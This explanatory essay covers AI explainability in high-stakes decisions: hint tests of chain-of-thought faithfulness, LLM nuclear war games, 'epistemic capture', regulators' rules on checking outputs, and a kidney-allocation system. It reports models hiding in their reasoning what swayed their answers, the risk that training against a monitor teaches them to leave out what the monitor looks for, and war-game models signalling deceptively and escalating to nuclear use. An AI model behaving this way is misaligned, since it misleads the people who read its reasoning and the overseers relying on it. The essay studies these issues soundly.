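A language model will give reasons for any answer when asked. Explaining a network that classifies missiles requires a separate method, such as feature attribution, but an officer who asks a language model why a convoy looks like preparation for war gets several clear paragraphs within seconds. Those reasons may be sensible but unrelated to how the model produced its answer.

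American military staff already have language models at work. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with about three million users, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. There is no public evidence that any leader has consulted a language model about using nuclear weapons. But in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who used to direct arms control policy at the US National Security Council, suggests that AI could recommend options to a president during a nuclear war, for instance by pointing out targets that other weapons had already destroyed.

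In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry that the conversational form of this advice encourages operators to think of the system as something like a human companion and to use it for untested tasks. The resemblance is misleading when an operator asks for reasons. A colleague explaining his advice usually remembers at least part of how he arrived at it, but a language model asked "why?" generates new text from the conversation so far, without necessarily using any record of how it produced the earlier answer.

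### Planting a hint

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates its answer from all the preceding text, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the answer also depends on calculations inside the network that never appear as text, and the written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

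In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check its chain of thought for any acknowledgement of the hint. The result is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

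*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7 per cent). The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, an older model from the same developer, scored 74.8 per cent, so a good result for one model can't be assumed to hold for related models.

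Somebody also has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. The main figures come from another language model, Claude Sonnet, acting as judge. A second, two-stage method gave different rates for the same models:

| Model | Two-stage method | Sonnet as judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | +7.7 |

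*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the military adopt purchasing standards for "monitorability", roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing. A contract that required a faithfulness rate of at least 85 per cent would exclude GPT-OSS-120B by one method and allow it by the other. The rate may also fall later if a developer trains the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, because this may only teach the model to leave out what the monitor looks for.

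The researchers knew to look for the hint because they had inserted it. An officer reading advice in a crisis doesn't know which influences to suspect, and some are hard to imagine. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. An officer would be unlikely to discover this effect from a rationale written in English. She could find it only by having the model reason in each language and comparing the answers. Researchers use the same kind of comparison to establish that a hint had an effect.

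### Nuclear war games

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a simulated conflict, and most of the models escalated. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis game between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

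Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all, in scenarios that included a test of an alliance, a race for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the model whose action was replaced was told.

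No model ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the violence. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. A deadline could also greatly change how a model played. Against the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. One model seemed passive in open-ended games, and an officer who had tested it only in exercises without a deadline would have thought it cautious, but it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline.

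How often the models went nuclear depends on what one counts. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the study as finding that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne himself calls strategic nuclear attack rare. The two statements are compatible if the 95 per cent refers to games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon of any size, which would be 20 games out of 21. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding on each, so it contained some 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

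$$1 - 0.91^{31} \approx 0.95$$

The 9 per cent figure is only an illustration, because real moves in a game aren't independent. But a headline figure of 95 per cent doesn't mean that a model asked once for advice would have a 95 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear strike.

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it in the language of strategists. In one passage, a model predicts that the rival state "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". In another, a model notes that the rival's signals and actions don't match, which could mean deception or poor impulse control, and recommends assuming deception. Payne designed the three steps partly to find out whether such reasons inform the decisions or only accompany them. If a model forecast that its rival would back down and then prepared for an attack, the forecast could hardly have guided its move.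 A move that fits the forecast is weaker evidence that the forecast guided it, since the same unstated influence could have produced both.

Jensen and colleagues instead asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 responses. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which has marketed a chatbot for classified government data. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and also recommended no escalation most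 often, in 58 per cent.

The researchers then changed details in the prompt and compared the answers, much as in the hint test. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Advice that depends on the country may be good strategy, but the benchmark can't show whether it is. The effect of the added sentences is more worrying, because a frightened official might well include them in a request for advice.

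Even without such changes, the answers were unstable. Each model received each prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For a third of these prompts, no option was chosen more than three times. The models had to give a short rationale for every answer, so an official who asked once would get a recommendation with reasons, but no sign that asking again might produce a different recommendation with its own reasons.

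### What the games leave out

In Payne's games the models played leaders, not advisers. No official read a model's recommendation, asked about it or ignored it, so the games can't show how much a model's advice would change what people do. The benchmark puts the model in an adviser's role, but nobody receives the advice. It also confines the answer to a fixed list, whereas a real adviser could suggest waiting for the next satellite pass or telephoning the other capital.

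There has been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to compare the models' answers with, so nobody can show that a rate of 8 per cent is wiser than one of 23 per cent. A low rate doesn't make a model safe, either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points out that a recommendation the model calculates to be less escalatory may still lead to catastrophe. It advises treating statistics on which models launch more often with "both skepticism and concern". Jack Shanahan, the retired general, similarly called war games "crucial, yet insufficient" in his 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, because no simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis.

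For these reasons, the games provide stronger evidence against using a model than for using it. If a sentence about national survival shifts a model's recommendations in a written exercise, its users should expect similar shifts in a crisis, when such sentences will be common. Restrained recommendations in 76 scenarios are much weaker evidence that the model will recommend restraint in the next one.

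### Epistemic capture

Shanahan returned to the subject on 11 September 2026 in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026). He repeats the usual warning about automation bias, then names a danger he considers "more insidious", which he calls "epistemic capture". His main message suggests what he means by this: the most serious risks may come from AI that has no authority over the weapons but changes the information around commanders and shapes "what commanders believe to be true".

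An officer shows automation bias when a model labels an object a missile and she believes it without checking. On the most natural reading of Shanahan's remarks, epistemic capture happens earlier, when a model selects and summarises the material she will use to form her own view. She can then be misled even if she checks everything she is given and reasons well.

Suppose 40 intelligence reports arrive overnight. Ten suggest preparations for war and 30 suggest a routine exercise. A model that treats alarming reports as more important passes on nine of the ten and three of the 30. Three-quarters of the reports the officer reads now point to war, compared with a quarter of the full set. All 12 are genuine, so she could verify them against their sources without finding an error, and a faithful explanation of any one of them would confirm what she already thought. She needs to know how many reports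 the model left out, and to read some of them.

Officials already describe military AI in similar terms. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, calls such systems "epistemic actors" because they determine which data count and how options reach commanders. A second INSS article adds that people can keep the formal authority to decide while a model filters the information they see.

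Human staffs have always filtered information too, but they omit different things, so one may notice what another has missed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that this variety will disappear. They distinguish automation bias from "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody is left to recognise what those models miss. If two command posts summarise their reports with the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because both summaries may contain the same errors.

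### Whether leaders would listen

The article in AI Frontiers argues that politicians trust their own judgement and would no more defer to an AI on a nuclear strike than on a nomination to the Supreme Court, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to share the decision. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, the lawyer Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons, and evidently doubts it.

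They are probably right about open deference, but a model can affect a decision without anyone deferring to it or even knowing that it was involved. CNN reported such a case on 18 September, and *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, retells it. In the spring of 2026, American forces received intelligence that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Armed troops took off in aircraft to board it. Minutes before the operation, officials still looking for corroboration discovered that the nuclear cargo was made up. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model, which had apparently combined intercepted signals with material from the internet and produced a false account.

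A person familiar with the events said they could have caused a war with China. The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, overstates the known facts, since the plan was to board a ship and nobody can say how China would have responded. Toyo Keizai credits the human in the loop, who did stop the operation. But the commanders who sent the aircraft believed an intelligence report, which is not the same as obeying a machine. The operation was stopped because of evidence from outside the model. If the officials had asked the model to justify its claim, it might well have produced more detail about a cargo that didn't exist.

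Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe other routes to nuclear war that don't involve deference to AI. AI can amplify people's existing blind spots, speed up escalation and bury decision-makers in information. The AI Frontiers article largely agrees. It predicts that AI will make a human decision for war more likely, partly through misperception, and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. The two sides therefore disagree more about where to look for the danger than about the danger itself. Keeping the launch decision in human hands would help a lot if deference were the main problem, but it doesn't protect against a false report that reaches the leader through people he trusts.

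### Uses of a rationale that may be untrue

An unfaithful rationale can still contain claims that someone can check. If a model cited a particular intercepted call as evidence that a ship carried centrifuge parts, an analyst could listen to the call and judge whether it supports the claim, even if the call hadn't determined the model's answer. The analyst would need the recording from the original archive, not the model's summary of it. A rationale that names no sources is much less useful for this purpose.

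A rationale can also contain predictions. For example, if the model attributes troop movements to an exercise, it can predict that the troops will return to barracks by the weekend. Payne's models had to forecast their opponents' moves, so their forecasts could be compared with what followed. Staff could score an adviser's predictions in the same way during a slow crisis, but they would not have time to do so after a missile alarm.

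Admissions deserve more weight than silence. When a chain of thought acknowledges that an improper cue influenced the answer, the reader has a good reason to discard the advice. When it acknowledges nothing, she can relax only a little. Suppose cues like those in the hint test sway one answer in five, and a model never mentions a cue that had no effect. With the average rate from *Lie to Me*, the chance that a cue swayed an answer whose reasoning mentions none is

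$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.303}{0.2 \times 0.303 + 0.8} \approx 7\%$$

Among the 12 models, the figure would be 13 per cent for the one that disclosed the least. These figures apply only to cues like those the researchers planted, and an adversary trying to steer the model would presumably use a different kind.

A stored rationale is also useful to an investigator, mainly as evidence about people. It records what the officer read before she acted, which may have persuaded her even if it misdescribes what the model computed.

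Perhaps the safest use of a model is to generate objections to a conclusion that people have already reached. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American intelligence research programme for software that evaluates and challenges analysts' findings. An analyst convinced that a ship is carrying weapons parts might read in the model's objections that the ship's owner has shipped farm machinery on the same route for years. She can check this in the port records, and if it is true, it counts against her theory regardless of why the model produced it.

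## How safety regulators judge explanations

An analyst can check a language model's claim about a ship against port records without knowing how the model arrived at it. American law leaves some medical software unregulated only if someone can check its output in this way. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations also ask whether somebody can verify an output before anyone acts on it, and they want other evidence when nobody can. These regulators don't oversee nuclear weapons, but they deal with systems whose mistakes can kill people, and they publish much of their reasoning.

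### The independent-review test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can consist entirely of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, sets out how the agency reads the exemption. To escape regulation, software must meet four conditions:

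- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It is intended to let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

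A neural network that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so even a good explanation cannot exempt it from regulation. For software that meets the first three conditions, whether it is regulated depends on what the clinician can find out. The FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language who the software is for, what inputs it needs, how the developer built and validated it, and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing them whether any of their patient's data were missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software.

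Two of the FDA's examples fail only this independent-review test. One program uses a patient's records and mammogram report to suggest follow-up. Its developer summarises the algorithm's performance and discloses that the training data came from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites. But the clinician can't tell which information from the record the program used, whether the developer kept training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The clinician knows which patient data it used, but she can't read the full studies or see which ones best match her patient.

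The FDA mostly wants evidence about the software as a whole, so its test is closer to London's case for validation than to a credit notice. The "key variables" resemble a feature attribution, but the FDA doesn't ask developers to prove that these are the variables the model used. The test also depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians review its recommendations, which a busy clinician may never do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to do usability testing. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that exposed a biased model's flaw did little to stop it misleading clinicians.

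If a decision is urgent, the quality of the explanation makes no difference. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot pass the independent-review test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Several of its examples differ mainly in how soon the clinician must act:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the software as a device |
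|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

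Regulators can oversee an AI tool without banning it. The FDA, for example, can require a developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling a sepsis alarm, and assess whether the alarm is safe and effective. The agency then does in advance some of the checking that the clinician has no time to do.

The FDA previously discussed time-critical use under the third condition, as software that directs the clinician's judgement. It issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the revision moved the limit to the independent-review test without changing the agency's overall approach. National Law Review spotted a leftover reference under the third condition, and the FDA removed its remaining references there in a correction on 29 January. The agency still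 hasn't defined "time-critical". The move clarifies the objection to such software, that a clinician in a hurry cannot check the advice.

Another change lets unregulated software give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Previously it had to offer a list, according to Hooper Lundy, another law firm. A list may not protect doctors much, even though it reminds them that there are alternatives. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists usually followed the first suggestion on a list even when both the suggestion and its justification were wrong.

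### What engineers, pilots and investigators need

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations by when people use them. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning (Issue 02), EASA groups "development & post-ops" explainability with the assurance of the model. These explanations help the engineers who build and approve a system, and the investigators who later work out what it did. EASA groups "operational" explainability with human factors, because it helps pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system while it runs.

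One of EASA's use cases is a system that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot. An engineer might need to know why its suggestions are worse near the boundary between two control centres. The pilot needs a much shorter explanation, such as the sector name beside the frequency, so that she can compare it with her chart. After an incident, an investigator would want the aircraft's position, the software version and what the screen displayed, which are available only if the system recorded them during the flight.

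In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The public American rules on AI in nuclear command largely leave open whether the human role is realistic. EASA's latest draft guidance extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). If nobody is present to read an explanation during operation, safety has to depend more on what engineers established beforehand.

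EASA would sometimes let approved aviation organisations use an AI tool without qualifying it (formally showing that it can be trusted for its task) if people fully and independently verify its outputs. Organisations that rely on an output without such verification in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Fully verifying a model's outputs requires checking every one of them. Suppose a model examines X-ray images of aircraft parts for cracks. An inspector who also examines every image, without seeing the model's answer, verifies all its outputs. If she examines only the images it flags, she will catch its false alarms but none of the cracks it misses. Adding an explanation to each flagged image wouldn't change this, because the dangerous errors are in images she doesn't examine.

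Most of this framework is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments on the latest concept paper until 12 August 2026. A second formal proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules, according to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article that quotes the agency.

### Limits around the model in nuclear power stations

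The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) oversee power stations and other civil uses of nuclear material. In 2024 they published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they describe as neither requirements nor guidance.

The regulators think it is not currently feasible to clearly interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but many AI systems give users little information about how they produce an output. The regulators' view is too sweeping for AI in general, since a short regression formula can be readable, but it describes large neural networks fairly well.

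They are not much more optimistic about testing. They know of no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and they consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. Test results can also become obsolete if the system keeps adapting to new data.

The regulators' main answer is to make the system around the AI model safe. For example, a model might adjust the flow of cooling water to save electricity, while a simple conventional controller blocks any setting below a safe minimum. If every setting the controller permits is safe, a poor choice by the model only wastes electricity, so engineers don't need to know why the model made it. They can concentrate on proving that the controller works, using methods that already exist for such equipment.

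When an AI failure could seriously affect safety, the regulators' requirements depend on whether people have time to verify the system's output before acting on it. If they do, the regulators want a robust verification process. With more autonomous systems, timely verification may be impossible, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. The regulators add that some consequences may be so severe that a plant operator would struggle to justify using AI at all.

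Engineers must also look for effects beyond the model's own output. The regulators describe a system that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. This could cause more turbine shutdowns, followed by reactor shutdowns that put unnecessary demands on the protection system. An explanation that a bearing showed little wear could be faithful and still omit these risks.

Limits work well when there are outputs that everyone agrees are safe. A missile-warning model has no such outputs, because reporting an attack and reporting none can both be catastrophic mistakes. In organ allocation, limits can partly protect patients. The British liver scheme places patients who will die very soon without a transplant ahead of those ranked by the score, so an error in the score cannot push them down. Any ranking of the other patients still gives a liver to one person and withholds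 it from another.

### A safety case for an organ-ranking model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into parts that somebody can challenge. This invented example concerns a model that ranks liver patients by their risk of dying without a transplant:

| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not underestimate the urgency of patients with liver cancer |
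| Argument | Its predicted number of deaths within a year matches the number that occurred |
| Evidence | It predicted 50 deaths among 500 earlier cancer patients who had no transplant, and the waiting-list records show 50 |
| Assumption | The waiting-list records include everyone who died |

Suppose that hospitals had taken 100 of the 500 patients off the list because their tumours had grown too large for a transplant, and that 80 of these patients died within the year. The waiting-list records would not include those deaths. The true death rate would be

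$$\frac{50 + 80}{500} = 26\%$$

instead of the 10 per cent that the model predicted. The evidence is accurate, but the assumption is false and the claim fails with it. More patients with the same gap in their records would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

A faithful explanation might have prompted someone to find the gap. It could show that a large tumour adds little to a patient's predicted risk, because many patients with large tumours left the list before they died. A liver specialist who found this odd might ask what had happened to those patients, but she would need death records to find out. After correcting the model, the hospital would have to keep collecting death records to show that the claim remained true.

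### Adding explanations to NHS safety files

Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. They were written for conventional software and do not define how to document an AI model's reasoning. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filling this gap with the outputs of explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME.

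The proposal has five checkpoints, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system after release. Gigiu illustrates them with a simulated early-warning model for sepsis. SHAP values averaged over many patients suggest that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard and retrain the model with additional data. New SHAP values look more balanced, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match what clinicians expect. The developers add both results to the safety case.

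Using explanations to find the hazard makes sense because developers can confirm a real fault by counting how many sepsis cases the model misses in patients with high lactate. If the SHAP values are misleading, the developers waste some time investigating a fault that doesn't exist.

The same methods are much weaker evidence that the developers have fixed the fault. The example gives no count of missed cases before and after retraining, so the retrained model could have better-looking SHAP values and still miss as many cases as before. An explanation that matches clinicians' expectations is plausible, but it may not reflect how the model actually reached its output.

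A calculation shows how little such a check may add. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous flaw, and that reviewers approve the explanations of 90 per cent of sound models and 80 per cent of flawed ones. The probability that an approved model is flawed is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 18\%$$

The safety file has grown by several pages of charts, but the probability of a flaw has fallen only from 20 to 18 per cent. If reviewers approved only 10 per cent of flawed models, the same charts would reduce that probability to about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by planting faults in test models, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did, and counting how many of the faults reviewers found.

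Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME can give variable results and recommends recording how stable those results are. This would reveal erratic explanations but not consistently wrong ones. For language models, Gigiu also accepts summaries of the chain of thought, although models in the hint tests often left out what had influenced their answers.

The paper is inconsistent about how much weight these outputs should carry. It calls them "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material". The first description is easier to defend, and it fits the paper's conclusion that explanations should not replace tests of performance, bias and safety. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a live NHS setting, as Gigiu acknowledges.

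### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many industries and places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act lists some high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The European Commission has drafted guidance on which systems qualify and invited comments until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

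Four articles of the Act bear directly on explanation, and each mainly serves a different reader:

| Article | What it requires of high-risk systems | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Investigator |
| 13, transparency | The organisation using the system can interpret its output, and has instructions that state its accuracy and limits | Organisation deploying it |
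| 14, human oversight | People can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output | Operator |
| 86, explanation of decisions | A person significantly affected can learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to most of the listed uses but not to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a borrower who was refused a loan could invoke it but a patient misdiagnosed by such a device could not. An organ-ranking model could be hard to classify. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services, but ranking eligible patients may not count as assessing eligibility. Whether a patient has the right could depend on how a court interpreted that wording.

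For credit decisions, the article adds to the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" but sets no test of whether it accurately reflects how the system produced its output, so a convincing but wrong explanation might go unchallenged.

The Act also requires evidence that does not depend on explanations. Providers must manage risks, examine their training data, document the system and show that it is accurate and robust. They must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. Providers of credit-scoring AI can carry out this assessment themselves, but an outside body must assess the high-risk medical devices described above. A patient can therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86 even though an outside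 body has checked the device, while a borrower can have that right even though only the provider has checked the credit-scoring system.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Aircraft makers would instead meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems through aviation rules, and EASA drafted its 2025 specifications in response to those requirements.

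Article 2 of the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not require a model built only for missile warning to keep logs or support human oversight, even if a private company made it. If the company also sold a version to a civilian organisation, the exclusion would not cover that use.

### Evidence in place of an explanation

The FDA, EASA and the civil nuclear regulators expect more evidence about a system when users cannot check its outputs. The AI Act has no separate rule for decisions that leave no time for checking, though it requires human oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

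| Regulator | If someone can check the output before acting | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Information on inputs, methods and studies, so that a clinician can judge the recommendation | Evidence to the FDA that the device is safe and effective |
| EASA, for tools | Full and independent verification of the outputs | Qualification at a level that matches the risk |
| Civil nuclear regulators | A robust process for verifying outputs | Proper functioning of the AI, or a more robust system that contains its failures |

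An organ-ranking model could meet the stricter demands in the right-hand column fairly well, because statisticians can test it against years of patient outcomes and the transplant body can spend months examining it before using it to rank anyone. The developers of a missile-warning model could not meet those demands well, but they would have a better chance of making its outputs checkable, for instance by keeping a separate sensor feed.

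## Designs that let an auditor check a decision

Whether anyone can check a system's outputs depends largely on its design. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, describe a system for donor kidneys whose rules a reviewer can read, and reject, before anyone acts on them. The system recommends whether to offer a kidney to patients in their ranked order or to abandon that order because the kidney might otherwise go to waste. It does not choose the recipient. The researchers tested it on past records, not on live offers.

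### Offers in order and out of sequence

When a kidney becomes available in the United States, the transplant network's software ranks the compatible patients on the waiting list. The local organ procurement organisation, which recovers the kidney, offers it to the patients' transplant centres in that order. Centres refuse many offers, and the kidney deteriorates while the search continues. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted.

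If the organisation expects the search to take too long, it can make an out-of-sequence offer. It skips the patients next in line and approaches a centre it thinks will accept, and that centre can give the kidney to any of its patients. Kidneys placed this way accounted for 22.6 per cent of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). The skipped centres may not know that a kidney was available for their patients.

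Yu and colleagues also looked at 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, the median wait on dialysis was 4.7 years for those who got the in-sequence kidneys and 2.7 years for those who got the out-of-sequence kidneys.

HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, objects to the practice. Its *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* describes the practice as generally contrary to network policy and adds that more organs have gone unused as it has become more common. A growing number of hard-to-place organs could explain both trends, so this doesn't prove that the offers fail to save organs. But a system that recommended such offers automatically would first need a policy that permits them.

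### How the system routes a kidney

The system predicts whether one of the first 100 patients on the list would take the kidney. In past records, centres and procurement organisations discarded 20 per cent of all kidneys, but 58 per cent of those that none of the first 100 patients had taken.

Let $p$ be the probability of early acceptance. The researchers assign a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney in order when none of the first 100 would take it, and a cost of $\beta$ to an unnecessary out-of-sequence offer. The expected costs are

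$$C_{\text{in order}} = 1 - p, \qquad C_{\text{out of sequence}} = \beta p$$

and they are equal when $p = 1/(1+\beta)$. The main results use $\beta = 0.5$, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. A kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance would therefore leave the ordered list, although one of the first 100 patients would probably have taken it. Someone who thought unfairness the worse mistake might set $\beta$ at 2. The threshold would then be one-third, and the same kidney would stay in order. No data can settle the value of $\beta$, but an auditor can see it and dispute it.

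Two interpretable models estimate $p$. One is a decision tree, and the other is a set of 80 rules taken from a much larger collection of trees. For each rule, the researchers calculated a 99 per cent confidence interval for the early acceptance rate, using records not used to build the models. A model makes a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. Three rules from the tree show the possible results. They use creatinine, in milligrams per decilitre, and the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and is higher for kidneys likely to fail sooner.

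| Kidney | Early acceptance rate | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| KDPI 42–60%, creatinine up to 1.675, little scarring | 68–76% | In order |
| The same, but creatinine above 1.675 and up to 2.595 | 38–65% | Out of sequence |
| KDPI up to 41%, creatinine up to 2.595, more scarring | 49–71% | None |

The system follows a recommendation if both models make it, or if one makes it and the other makes none. If neither recommends anything, or they contradict each other, the system leaves the decision about the kidney to a person. In the study, a more powerful black-box model called XGBoost stood in for that person, so the results don't show how well people would decide those cases.

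### How well the routing worked

The records covered 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. The researchers left out the pandemic years and donors whose kidneys had already gone out of sequence. They kept 21,574 kidneys for the final test.

| How the system decided | Kidneys | Rules correct | XGBoost correct on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% |
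| Only the tree made a recommendation | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set made one | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 1,393 (6.5%) | – | 70.4% |

The rules did almost as well as XGBoost where the two models agreed, but poorly where only one made a recommendation. A narrow interval means the researchers know the acceptance rate for a group of kidneys precisely, but they still can't tell whether a particular kidney will be accepted. If 70 per cent of the kidneys matching a rule are accepted early, offering all of them in allocation order is still the wrong decision for the other 30 per cent.

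The system also deferred some of the wrong kidneys. XGBoost was more accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those a single model had decided. If the system had acted only when both models agreed, the average penalty per kidney would have fallen from 0.143 to 0.135, assuming the human reviewers did as well as XGBoost. The system would also have deferred three times as many kidneys.

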